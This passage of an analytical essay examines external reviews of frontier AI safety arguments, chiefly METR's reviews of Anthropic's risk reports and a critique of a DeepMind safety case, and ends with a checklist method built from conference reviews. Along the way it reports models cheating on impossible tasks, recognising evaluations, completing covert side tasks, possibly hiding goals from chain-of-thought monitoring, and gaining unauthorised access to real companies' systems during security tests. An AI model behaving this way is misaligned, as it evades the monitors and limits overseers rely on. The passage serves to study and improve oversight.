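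The reviewers chose the three most promising counter-cases from a longer list of ideas. No independent party judged whether the objections were correct. The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the three but left the diagrams out of the published paper to save space, which makes it harder for readers to test the counter-cases in the way the reviewers tested DeepMind's case.

### Whether the reviewers used the right standard

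The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to support a deployment decision, though they said they could not tell whether DeepMind had done so or had intended it as research.

Some evidence suggests that the safety case had a research purpose. The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* that the reviewers consulted describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and does not use them as explicit criteria for accepting risk. In the announcement of that version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it reviews safety cases before external launches when a model reaches a relevant critical capability level, where the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. DeepMind had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no such level, so this policy would not have required a safety case.

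However, DeepMind used the same tests in its public assessment of the model. In the model card, DeepMind cites the paper, reports the test results, and concludes from its assessments as a whole that Gemini 2.5 Pro is "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". An experimental version of the model was available in March 2025, before the paper came out in May. Most likely, the tests contributed to DeepMind's safety assessment, and its researchers published the full argument afterwards.

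The choice of standard affects some criticisms much more than others. A research paper does not need a complete record of hazards, a numerical risk target or proof that the company manages changes properly, but a deployment case for a system that could cause severe harm probably does. Other criticisms, such as that nine tests are similar or that a general claim has a counter-example, apply to both.

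The reviewers' standard is useful for judging whether the case could justify using a model. It is a less fair measure of how well DeepMind's researchers did their work, and the reviewers acknowledged that the shortcomings reflected the state of the field. They also praised DeepMind for presenting its argument more clearly than most developers do.

DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review, and the reviewers do not say whether it commented on their draft. DeepMind published its revised framework on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. The revision therefore cannot be a response to the published review, though DeepMind may have seen a draft by then. The framework now requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. The new level for stealth and situational awareness is in a lower category, for which DeepMind promises to assess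 the remaining risk but not to write a safety case.

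## Successive reviews of AI developers' risk reports and system cards

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case rarely learned how the company would answer them. METR, an organisation that measures what frontier models can do on their own, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times and usually questioned Anthropic's staff during these reviews. It has also published some of the outcomes, including which criticisms it withdrew and why.

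| Review | What Anthropic was arguing about | METR's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
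| November 2026 | Automated research by models up to July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

Sabotage here means actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Automated research means AI systems doing scientific work, especially on improving AI, with little human help. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion every time, so its criticisms are mostly about whether Anthropic had shown it was true.

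### How METR grades an argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) introduced a grading scheme that METR kept, with small changes, in its next two reviews. METR assesses each of Anthropic's main claims on three points:

- **Adequacy of information.** Did Anthropic present its evidence clearly, or could it easily have cleared up an ambiguity by sharing more?
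- **Analytical rigour.** Does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as confident as the evidence allows?
- **Agreement.** Does METR believe the claim, given all the evidence it knows of?

METR then grades each criticism by how much it affects the main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to a supporting claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it.

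METR found no critical issues in the first three reviews, but this is limited evidence of the quality of Anthropic's arguments, because the grade also depends on what else METR knows. In May 2026 METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough. By then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. In the break-in example, a reviewer using this scale might call badly chosen exercises a critical issue on the day of release, but call the same exercises only a significant issue after a year in which no customer reported a break-in.

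### Questions that a reply settled

The March 2026 review shows most clearly the effect replies can have. Anthropic gave METR a draft report on 11 February, and METR asked for more detail on over two dozen points. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on 12 March, so anyone can compare them.

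In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, some criticisms carry the label "resolved by private correspondence". METR used this when Anthropic's reply persuaded it to drop an issue but the report itself did not contain the answer. The February version has three, all of which METR had first graded as minor:

- Anthropic had given the model impossible tasks to see whether it would cheat. METR suggested checking whether the model's written reasoning mentioned its decisions to cheat, and Anthropic replied that it generally did.
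- Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it in testing. It had reported that the test failed to bring out the model's full ability, but not how the model scored. It told METR that the score was low.
- Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, and Anthropic explained.

METR also downgraded a larger issue from significant to minor after Anthropic replied with more results. Anthropic had scanned the simulated tasks it uses in training for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR first found the information about this scan inadequate. The results Anthropic added included the scan's failure on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had looked over those tasks and found nothing to suggest that they were worse than the rest.

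These questions arose because Anthropic hadn't disclosed answers it already had. Readers of the public report still don't have some of those answers. They know that an explanation for the fall in refusals satisfied METR, but they don't know what the explanation was. Outsiders may therefore keep asking a question that the best-informed reviewer has stopped asking.

Opus 4.6 did worryingly well on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic replied to METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the results suggested. The reply made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

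### Which criticisms survived revision

METR listed 8 significant and 15 minor issues in its review of the February version, and 6 significant and 9 minor ones in its review of the March version. Anthropic sent its revision six days after receiving the draft review. It had heard some of the questions earlier but had little time for new research.

Most of the issues that disappeared needed a better explanation. METR had objected twice that Anthropic had not explained the reasoning behind a sentence, and once that it had conflated two claims. METR removed two significant issues. One was that Anthropic had not said which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The other was that it had focused on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, when a model could also pick up bad goals at other stages.

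Most of the six significant issues that METR kept would take new experiments to settle. Four concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations meant to reveal bad goals. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. The assessment had also missed some known examples of misbehaviour, which suggested that it might have missed others. A fifth issue was that nobody had made a full effort to draw out and directly measure the model's ability to reason in ways that people cannot read.

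Anthropic could have resolved the sixth criticism in one sentence. METR wanted it to state, as it had in 2025, that its conclusion assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model better opportunities for sabotage. METR does not say why Anthropic left the condition out. Including it would have obliged Anthropic to reconsider its conclusion if a large competitor adopted Claude. A criticism can therefore go unresolved because the answer is inconvenient as well as because it is hard to find.

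The 2025 review followed a similar course. METR's draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three and nine. Some of these were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

### An answer that changed

In 2025 METR also sent Anthropic what it called an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions for the company to confirm. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. Several others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn not to write about them, and their absence from the chain of thought is then weaker evidence that the model has none.

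Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about this in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic already had the evidence but had not examined it closely enough to know what it showed, so this case is neither clearly a missing disclosure nor clearly a missing test. Its first answer was reasonable but turned out to be incomplete, much like that of the QNX programmers who said they always published their results. A developer's quick assurance is a reason to ask again, especially when much of the argument depends on it.

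METR had planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies in that one.

The doubt remained in the published review. One of its three significant issues was that the model might hide bad goals without ever writing about them, particularly if training had discouraged it from writing about them. The subject came up again in August 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* included a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". Mowshowitz does not work for METR, but he probably did not find the problem independently, because the section carries a number from Anthropic's report and appears to respond to something Anthropic had disclosed there.

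### One survey, reviewed twice

Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

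In March, METR treated this as a minor issue. It thought Anthropic's summary overstated the result, and that people might have felt pressure to change their answers. METR still accepted that all five had changed them.

METR returned to the survey in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. This time Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR rated this as a significant issue in the first version of its review, but removed the issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

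Anthropic also showed METR the wording of the survey, which revealed a worse problem. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 clear answers of "unlikely" could not establish that the risk was very low. The survey's title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the label above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both might have made people more likely to give reassuring answers.

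METR's second review reduced the concern that Anthropic had pressed people hard in the follow-up conversations. METR saw no reason to think it had, though it read only summaries of those conversations.

Asking again helped here because METR had access to more material the second time. Five outsiders reading the same public summary would have been right to complain about the small sample, but would not have found the miscount.

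METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Reviewers can be right to keep criticising an argument even if the system is safe.

### The reviews of autumn 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported.

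*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

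The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier, private information had mostly settled METR's questions in Anthropic's favour. Readers can therefore be wrong to assume that undisclosed evidence would reassure them.

In November, METR published two documents based on far greater access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

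Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Because METR had full access, its questions had shifted from what Anthropic knew to how to interpret the evidence. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

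### Five recurring concerns

The table follows five concerns through these reviews. A dash means that METR did not list the concern in that review.

| Concern | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Significant issue | Significant issue that survived revision | – | Anthropic listed it as a limitation in August |
| Weak evidence for upper limits on ability | Minor issues | One of METR's two main objections | Significant issues | METR thought in November that models might have crossed a threshold |
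| Unclear or badly placed thresholds | One significant and one minor issue | One significant issue, which revision removed, and one minor issue, which stayed | Significant issue | Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in August |
| Untested monitoring | Recommendation | Recommendation | – | A METR employee found new vulnerabilities |
| Claims that outsiders cannot verify | METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers | Some answers stayed in private correspondence | Much of the evidence was not public | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

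Evaluation awareness is the clearest case of a question that reviewers repeated because nobody had answered it. In 2025 METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without writing anything about it. In March 2026 it asked how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests and how this affected its behaviour. By August, the limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included a section headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic had accepted that the doubt was reasonable, but under Assurance 2.0 it would also have to show that the remaining risk was tolerable before anyone could close the question.

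**Upper limits on ability** became more important with each model. In 2025 METR's complaints were minor because Opus 4 was clearly far from capable of serious sabotage. METR still recommended that Anthropic find ways to set limits for models that could do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Less than four months later, Anthropic was relying mainly on the staff survey. By October 2026 METR's own agreement that the risk was low depended mostly on the models' limited abilities, a claim for which it had repeatedly found Anthropic's evidence thin. METR also has other evidence about those abilities, including its own tests.

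METR asked several different questions about **thresholds**. In 2025 it asked how complex a task a model would have to complete to sabotage safety research or poison training data. It asked a similar question in February 2026, but dropped it after Anthropic revised its report. It also asked how much misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals, and kept that question after the revision. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's threshold came too late. Anthropic had argued that AI could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

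Monitoring is the concern that later events confirmed most directly. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic test its monitors on models trained to misbehave or on incidents that people had found. In March 2026 it recommended deliberate attacks on several of Anthropic's review processes and said the company should monitor nearly all use of its coding tool instead of 10%. According to METR, one of its employees later spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had made these points as recommendations, outside its list of graded issues, so a reader who looked only at the issues graded significant would have missed them.

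### How much the repetition proves

The five recurring concerns are weaker evidence of five gaps than they appear, because METR wrote nearly everything in the table. Its reviewers had read the earlier reviews and used the same headings and grades each time. METR had published a significant issue about evaluation awareness in October 2025, so its reviewers could hardly have come to that question fresh in March 2026.

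METR had also read internal reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team examines. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger alongside METR's. METR had received a draft of that internal review shortly after it started work. It received another draft from the team during the Opus 4.6 review and an internal review of the February 2026 report before it wrote the May one. If METR and Anthropic's team object to the same thing, readers cannot treat the objections as independent. METR could fix this with little effort by recording its own doubts before opening the internal review.

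The August 2026 report also contains about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which Claude comments on an argument about the safety of Anthropic's own models. Its approval would be weak evidence, because a model with hidden goals would have a reason to approve. Its objections would deserve more attention, but they might not be independent, because METR's earlier reviews are public and Claude could be repeating criticisms from its training data or from documents it was given.

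The amount of repetition also depends on how strictly questions are matched. The two questions about evaluation awareness are close to a strict match, because one experiment measuring how often a model recognises tests and how its behaviour then changes would do much to settle both. The threshold questions are only loosely related, and a stricter count would split that row into at least three. The March and May objections to the survey are about the same 16 people. They make up most of the apparent repetition in the row on upper limits for 2026, and they concern one weak piece of evidence that Anthropic used in two reports.

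The last row, unlike the others, records a drawback of secrecy, though the secrecy may be justified. METR thought the redactions in 2025 were reasonable, and in March 2026 it judged that publishing the redacted passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic and taught the public little. These claims may all be true, but outsiders can't use them to decide whether the other four concerns are still open.

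Evidence from people who do not share METR's history is more useful. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case, who assessed a different developer by a different method, also doubted whether a model's failures in tests could show the limits of what it would do in real use. Together with METR's findings, this suggests that the field lacks an accepted way to establish upper limits on ability, and that Anthropic is not unusually careless. For monitoring, the best evidence is the three-week test, because a successful attack on a monitor proves more than another reviewer's suspicion that attacks might succeed.

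### Problems outside the table

Two serious problems emerged in 2026 that a count of METR's significant issues would not have revealed. The first was a security incident that Anthropic found almost by accident. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

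That incident had therefore already happened when METR reviewed the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6. METR wrote in March that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This was still accurate, since the January incident occurred in a test of an early version of the model. But a lack of known incidents depends partly on how thoroughly anyone has looked. METR had made this point in October 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents and share them with reviewers. METR made that recommendation once, at the end of a review, and identified the weakness well.

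On evaluation awareness, reviewers mostly worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In these incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and damaged other people's security.

The second problem was in an area that METR did not cover. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed this in August. METR's May review dealt only with automated research, and METR rightly stated that it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons and lacked expertise in those fields. Further METR reviews of the research section would not have uncovered the missing filters.

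### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for financial auditors, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

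Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued earlier that month for giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He called this the key step in making a developer's commitments verifiable, and compared it to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on the point most central to Gyges, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

Social ties would affect METR's findings unevenly. They might make reviewers slower to reject a friend's conclusion. METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all five reviews, which is consistent with either low risk or lenient reviewers. The ties give METR no obvious reason to invent criticisms, so its repeated objections are easier to believe than its repeated agreement. They could still leave METR with some of Anthropic's blind spots, because people who often talk to each other tend to find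 the same assumptions natural.

Anthropic's formal control over the reviews has loosened. In 2025 it reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, with an informal understanding that it was checking only for leaks. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May 2026 reviews and the one in October. It never did, and the only redaction to these reviews came in March, when METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. But outsiders can't tell whether the veto made reviewers write more cautiously.

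On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reported that six METR employees received company computers, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. It also reported that Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's published analysis of risk. The October review came out five days later but followed the old terms, because METR had started it before the announcement. In the November documents Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether they affected its findings.

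These changes answer part of the criticism. Six people with wide access can check far more than a few people reading a report, and readers now know when something is missing. But the changes do not let METR stop a release, and Anthropic still chooses who gets access. A review by a second organisation with the same access and no knowledge of METR's list would do more to show which concerns are real than further reviews by METR.

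### Scoring many companies on the same criteria

METR can pursue a question in depth, but only at companies that give it access. Other researchers score many developers' public documents against a single set of criteria. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, said at what level of model capability they would pause development, or had a systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

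The second of those findings resembles METR's complaints about thresholds, although different people reached it using a different method on different documents. That makes it more likely that unclear thresholds are a weakness of the whole field. But the twelve low scores on that criterion are not independent criticisms, because one team decided that thresholds for pausing were important and then assessed every company on them.

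*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* similarly reviews the information that developers publish about their models. Its first edition, in 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators, with an average score of 37. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, and the average rose to 58. Some developers supplied information that they had never made public. Part of the shortfall in the first edition was therefore due to missing disclosure, as with the smaller METR questions that Anthropic answered.

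Fixed criteria allow fair comparisons between companies and across years. METR's reviews are poorly suited to such comparisons because the models, sections and access kept changing. However, fixed criteria only cover omissions that someone anticipated. A reviewer could use an indicator to record that Anthropic had published the result of a staff survey, but only someone who read the questionnaire would notice that the lowest possible answer was "<50%". Similarly, every company could meet a criterion for looking for unknown risks and still miss the same one.

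Scoring also works best when developers make comparable claims, which they do not yet do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Until there is, two companies could both earn a point for reporting a test of evaluation awareness, even if one measured how the model's behaviour changed and the other only asked the model whether it thought it was being tested.

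## Turning repeated criticisms into a checklist

For those scoring schemes, researchers decided in advance what developers should disclose. Criteria can also come from reviewers' past criticisms. Liu and colleagues built a checklist this way from thousands of conference reviews, hoping to make a paper's verdict depend less on which few people review it.

### From reviews to questions

The method has eight steps, and a language model does most of the reading:

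1. Split each review into single claims.
2. Label each claim by type, such as a fact, a request or an opinion, and by what would settle it: the paper, other research, the outside world or nothing.
3. Keep only the facts and requests that the paper itself can settle.
4. Replace details that belong to one paper, such as table numbers and the names of rare methods, with placeholders.
5. Convert each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers.
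6. Merge claims that make exactly the same point.
7. Join similar claims into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until everything forms a single tree.
8. Cut across the tree at some level and write a question for each group at that level.

Suppose a reviewer of the break-in case writes, "Please rerun the exercises with the software that real attackers use." The language model would restate this as a statement that a reader can mark true or false: "The case reports a test with the software that real attackers use." A reviewer of another case might ask for tests with a better web browser. Both requests could end up under the question "Did the testers give the model suitable tools?"

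The NeurIPS tree was built from 15,118 claims. Cutting it near the top gives broad questions, such as whether a paper compares its method with enough others, while cutting it near the bottom gives narrow ones, such as whether the paper reports experiments on any of three named datasets.

### Choosing how finely to cut

Liu and colleagues choose the level that scores highest on the subtraction described earlier, which they call expected correlated agreement:

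expected correlated agreement = A_same − A_diff

- A_same is the share of a reviewer's claims that fall under a question another reviewer of the same paper also raised.
- A_diff is the share that fall under a question a reviewer of a different paper also raised.

The break-in case and a second invented case illustrate how this works. The second is an argument that a customer-service model will not reveal private data. Each case has two reviewers, and each reviewer makes two claims, for a total of eight.

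| Question | Who asks it | Claims matched within a case | Claims matched across cases | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will monitor the model after release? | All four reviewers | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Did the testers use good enough tools? | Both reviewers of the break-in case | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| Did anyone check the scoring? | One reviewer of the privacy case | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Did the tests cover other languages? | The other reviewer of the privacy case | 0% | 0% | 0 |
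| **Total** | | **75%** | **50%** | **25 points** |

Four of the eight claims are about monitoring. Each matches a claim in the other review of the same case and in both reviews of the other case, so the two percentages cancel for these four. The whole score comes from the two claims about tools, which match only within the break-in case.

A broader grouping might merge tools, scoring and languages into "Was the testing adequate?" All four reviewers would then have raised both remaining questions, and the score would be 100% − 100% = 0. A narrower grouping might separate the two claims about tools, because one reviewer mentioned hacking software and the other password lists. The score would then be 50% − 50% = 0. Of the three groupings, only the original shows that the reviewers of the break-in case noticed something particular to it.

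Liu and colleagues prove that the score is a sum of covariances, one for each question. A question adds to the score if one reviewer writes more about it on the papers where other reviewers tend to raise it. If reviewers raise a question equally often on every paper, its covariance is zero.

The table shows the scores for real reviews. The last column comes from a separate check, in which a language model answered every question on the list for 16 NeurIPS papers. Liu and colleagues counted how many of 32 human criticisms fell under a question where the model reported a problem.

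| Questions on the list | Score, NeurIPS 2021 | Score, ICLR 2022 | Human criticisms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 31 of 32 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 30 of 32 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 27 of 32 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 18 of 32 |
| 6,000 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 7 of 32 |

A list of 100 questions scored highest at both conferences, so Liu and colleagues chose that length. At NeurIPS, though, the 95% confidence intervals for 100 questions (9.0 to 11.3) and 50 questions (8.5 to 11.1) largely overlap. The scores in the last column also overstate how well short lists do, because a general complaint about a paper's comparisons counts as finding whichever specific comparison the human reviewer found missing.

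### Questions that every document deserves

The monitoring question scores zero in the invented example, even though both developers may have no plan for monitoring their models. The question would stay on the checklist, since every claim in the tree belongs to some group. But it doesn't affect where to cut the tree, and ranking questions by their contribution would put it last, tied with the questions that only one person asked.

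There is evidence that safety documents share weaknesses of this kind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared system cards and similar reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example of a test question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, or a description of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Reviewers who asked all three companies for these things would have identified a real gap each time, but their questions would have added nothing to the score.

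A developer can avoid this loss by keeping a separate list of the questions that reviewers ask about nearly every document, then checking whether the documents answer them. For example, if reviewers keep asking about monitoring, they are probably doing so out of habit if most safety cases already describe it, but the field has a gap if none do.

The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' mathematical guarantee for their method. Under certain conditions, the highest-scoring list reduces error by at least (1 − κ)/ρ times as much as the best candidate list would. ρ is the largest ratio between two questions' benefits per point of score, and κ is the average share of a question's benefit that the other questions duplicate. With ρ = 1.25 and κ = 0.2, the fraction is 0.64. But one condition is that a question with a score of zero does not help reviewers at all, which would be false for the monitoring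 question if both developers had forgotten to make a plan.

### Simulated committees

Testing the checklist properly would take dozens of independent reviewers for each paper, so Liu and colleagues used language models to simulate reviewers for 30 papers from each conference. Each unaided reviewer looked at one branch of the tree, with ten narrow questions to consider, and then scored the paper from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the average score across all branches (49 branches for NeurIPS and 47 for ICLR) as the correct answer. Other simulated reviewers worked through a whole checklist before scoring. The table gives the average squared difference between a committee's score and the correct answer.

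| | One reviewer | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, no checklist | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| NeurIPS, official checklist | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| NeurIPS, learned checklist | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| ICLR, no checklist | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| ICLR, learned checklist | 0.34 | 0.21 |

For a committee of three reviewers, the learned checklist reduced the error by 58% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR. Among the lengths tested, a checklist of 100 questions also gave the lowest error for every committee of three or more reviewers, which supports using expected correlated agreement to choose the length.

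Much of the improvement over unaided reviewers comes from the design of the simulation. The unaided reviewers disagreed partly because the researchers told each of them to look at a different part of the paper, while those with a checklist all considered the same 100 questions. Liu and colleagues did check that the simulated reviewers disagreed about as much as real ones. The variance of the simulated NeurIPS scores was 0.84, compared with 0.93 within a real committee. However, the simulation did not reproduce which papers divided the real reviewers.

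The comparison with the official NeurIPS checklist may not be quite fair either. The learned checklist came from the same tree as the branches that defined the correct answer, which could give it an advantage.

### Less variation, more bias

A checklist makes reviewers more alike, but it can also push them all in the same direction. The error for a committee of N reviewers is:

error = variance of one reviewer / N + bias²

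Bias is the difference between the average score with the checklist and the average without it. Adding reviewers averages out their individual differences but does not remove a slant they share.

At NeurIPS, the learned checklist cut the variance from 0.82 to about 0.14 but added a squared bias of about 0.07. For a committee of N reviewers, the error is therefore 0.82/N without the checklist and 0.14/N + 0.07 with it. These are equal when N is about 9.7, so committees of ten or more do at least as well without the checklist. At ICLR, the squared bias was 0.16, and committees did as well without the checklist once they had five reviewers.

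Liu and colleagues defined the correct answer as the average opinion of unaided reviewers, so a large enough unaided committee was bound to come closer to it. The results therefore don't show that large groups think better without a checklist. The experiment measures the committee size at which the harm from a shared slant outweighs the benefit of consistency. That size was five, smaller than the group of six who reviewed DeepMind's safety case, but nobody knows whether it would be similar for safety reviews.

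### A ranking task for people

Liu and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set on making neural networks smaller and the other on making them harder to fool. Each person had a checklist for one set but not the other. For every pair of papers in a ranking, the researchers checked whether the person had put them in the same order as their average NeurIPS ratings.

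Participants put 48% of pairs (about 29 of 60) in the wrong order without the checklist and 22% (about 13 of 60) with it. Unlike in the simulation, the checklist reduced both parts of the error. The variance fell from 0.24 to 0.16, and the squared bias fell from 0.24 to 0.057.

The difference is large for a small experiment, but the checklist questions may not explain all of it. A language model had already filled in the checklist for each paper, so participants could also see the results of the model's reading. Without the completed checklist, they did little better than chance. To separate the two effects, some participants would need a blank checklist, or an AI summary that did not use the questions.

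### Using the method on safety arguments

The most immediate obstacle is the lack of reviews. The NeurIPS checklist drew on more than 2,000 reviews of about 300 papers, but only a handful of full reviews of frontier AI safety arguments are public. Those few also fit the measure poorly, because METR wrote all five of the reviews of Anthropic's reports described above, and the six reviewers of DeepMind's case did not publish their separate lists. Any difference between the criticisms of the two companies could therefore come from the reviewers. Companies could pool their private reviews, or use safety cases from aviation and medicine. Those older cases would supply useful questions about evidence and reasoning, but probably none about evaluation awareness.

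The method's third step causes a more lasting problem because it keeps only criticisms that can be settled from the document alone. Liu and colleagues checked whether criticisms were correct in part of the NeurIPS data, and 71% of the criticisms in that part could be settled this way. The proportion may well be lower for safety arguments, as the break-in case suggests.

| Criticism | What would settle it | What the method would probably keep |
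|---|---|---|
| The case does not say which tools the testers used | The document | All of it |
| The scoring software may have recorded successes as failures | The test logs | At most, "Does the case report a check of the scoring?" |
| The model may have broken into a network in someone else's tests | Evidence from elsewhere | Nothing, or a question about whether the case mentions such tests |
| Forty failures are too few to justify the claim | Expert judgement | Nothing |

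The last three criticisms could each overturn the conclusion. The filter would also remove the CrowdStrike counter-example from the review of DeepMind's case, because that example depends on events outside the document. Liu and colleagues had a good reason for the filter, since language models answer questions about a text more reliably than questions of judgement. For a safety checklist, people would need to answer the questions the filter removes.

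The method's goal also differs from that of a safety review. It is meant to reproduce the average opinion of unaided reviewers, which is useful for treating conference papers consistently, but the average reviewer of a safety case can be wrong.

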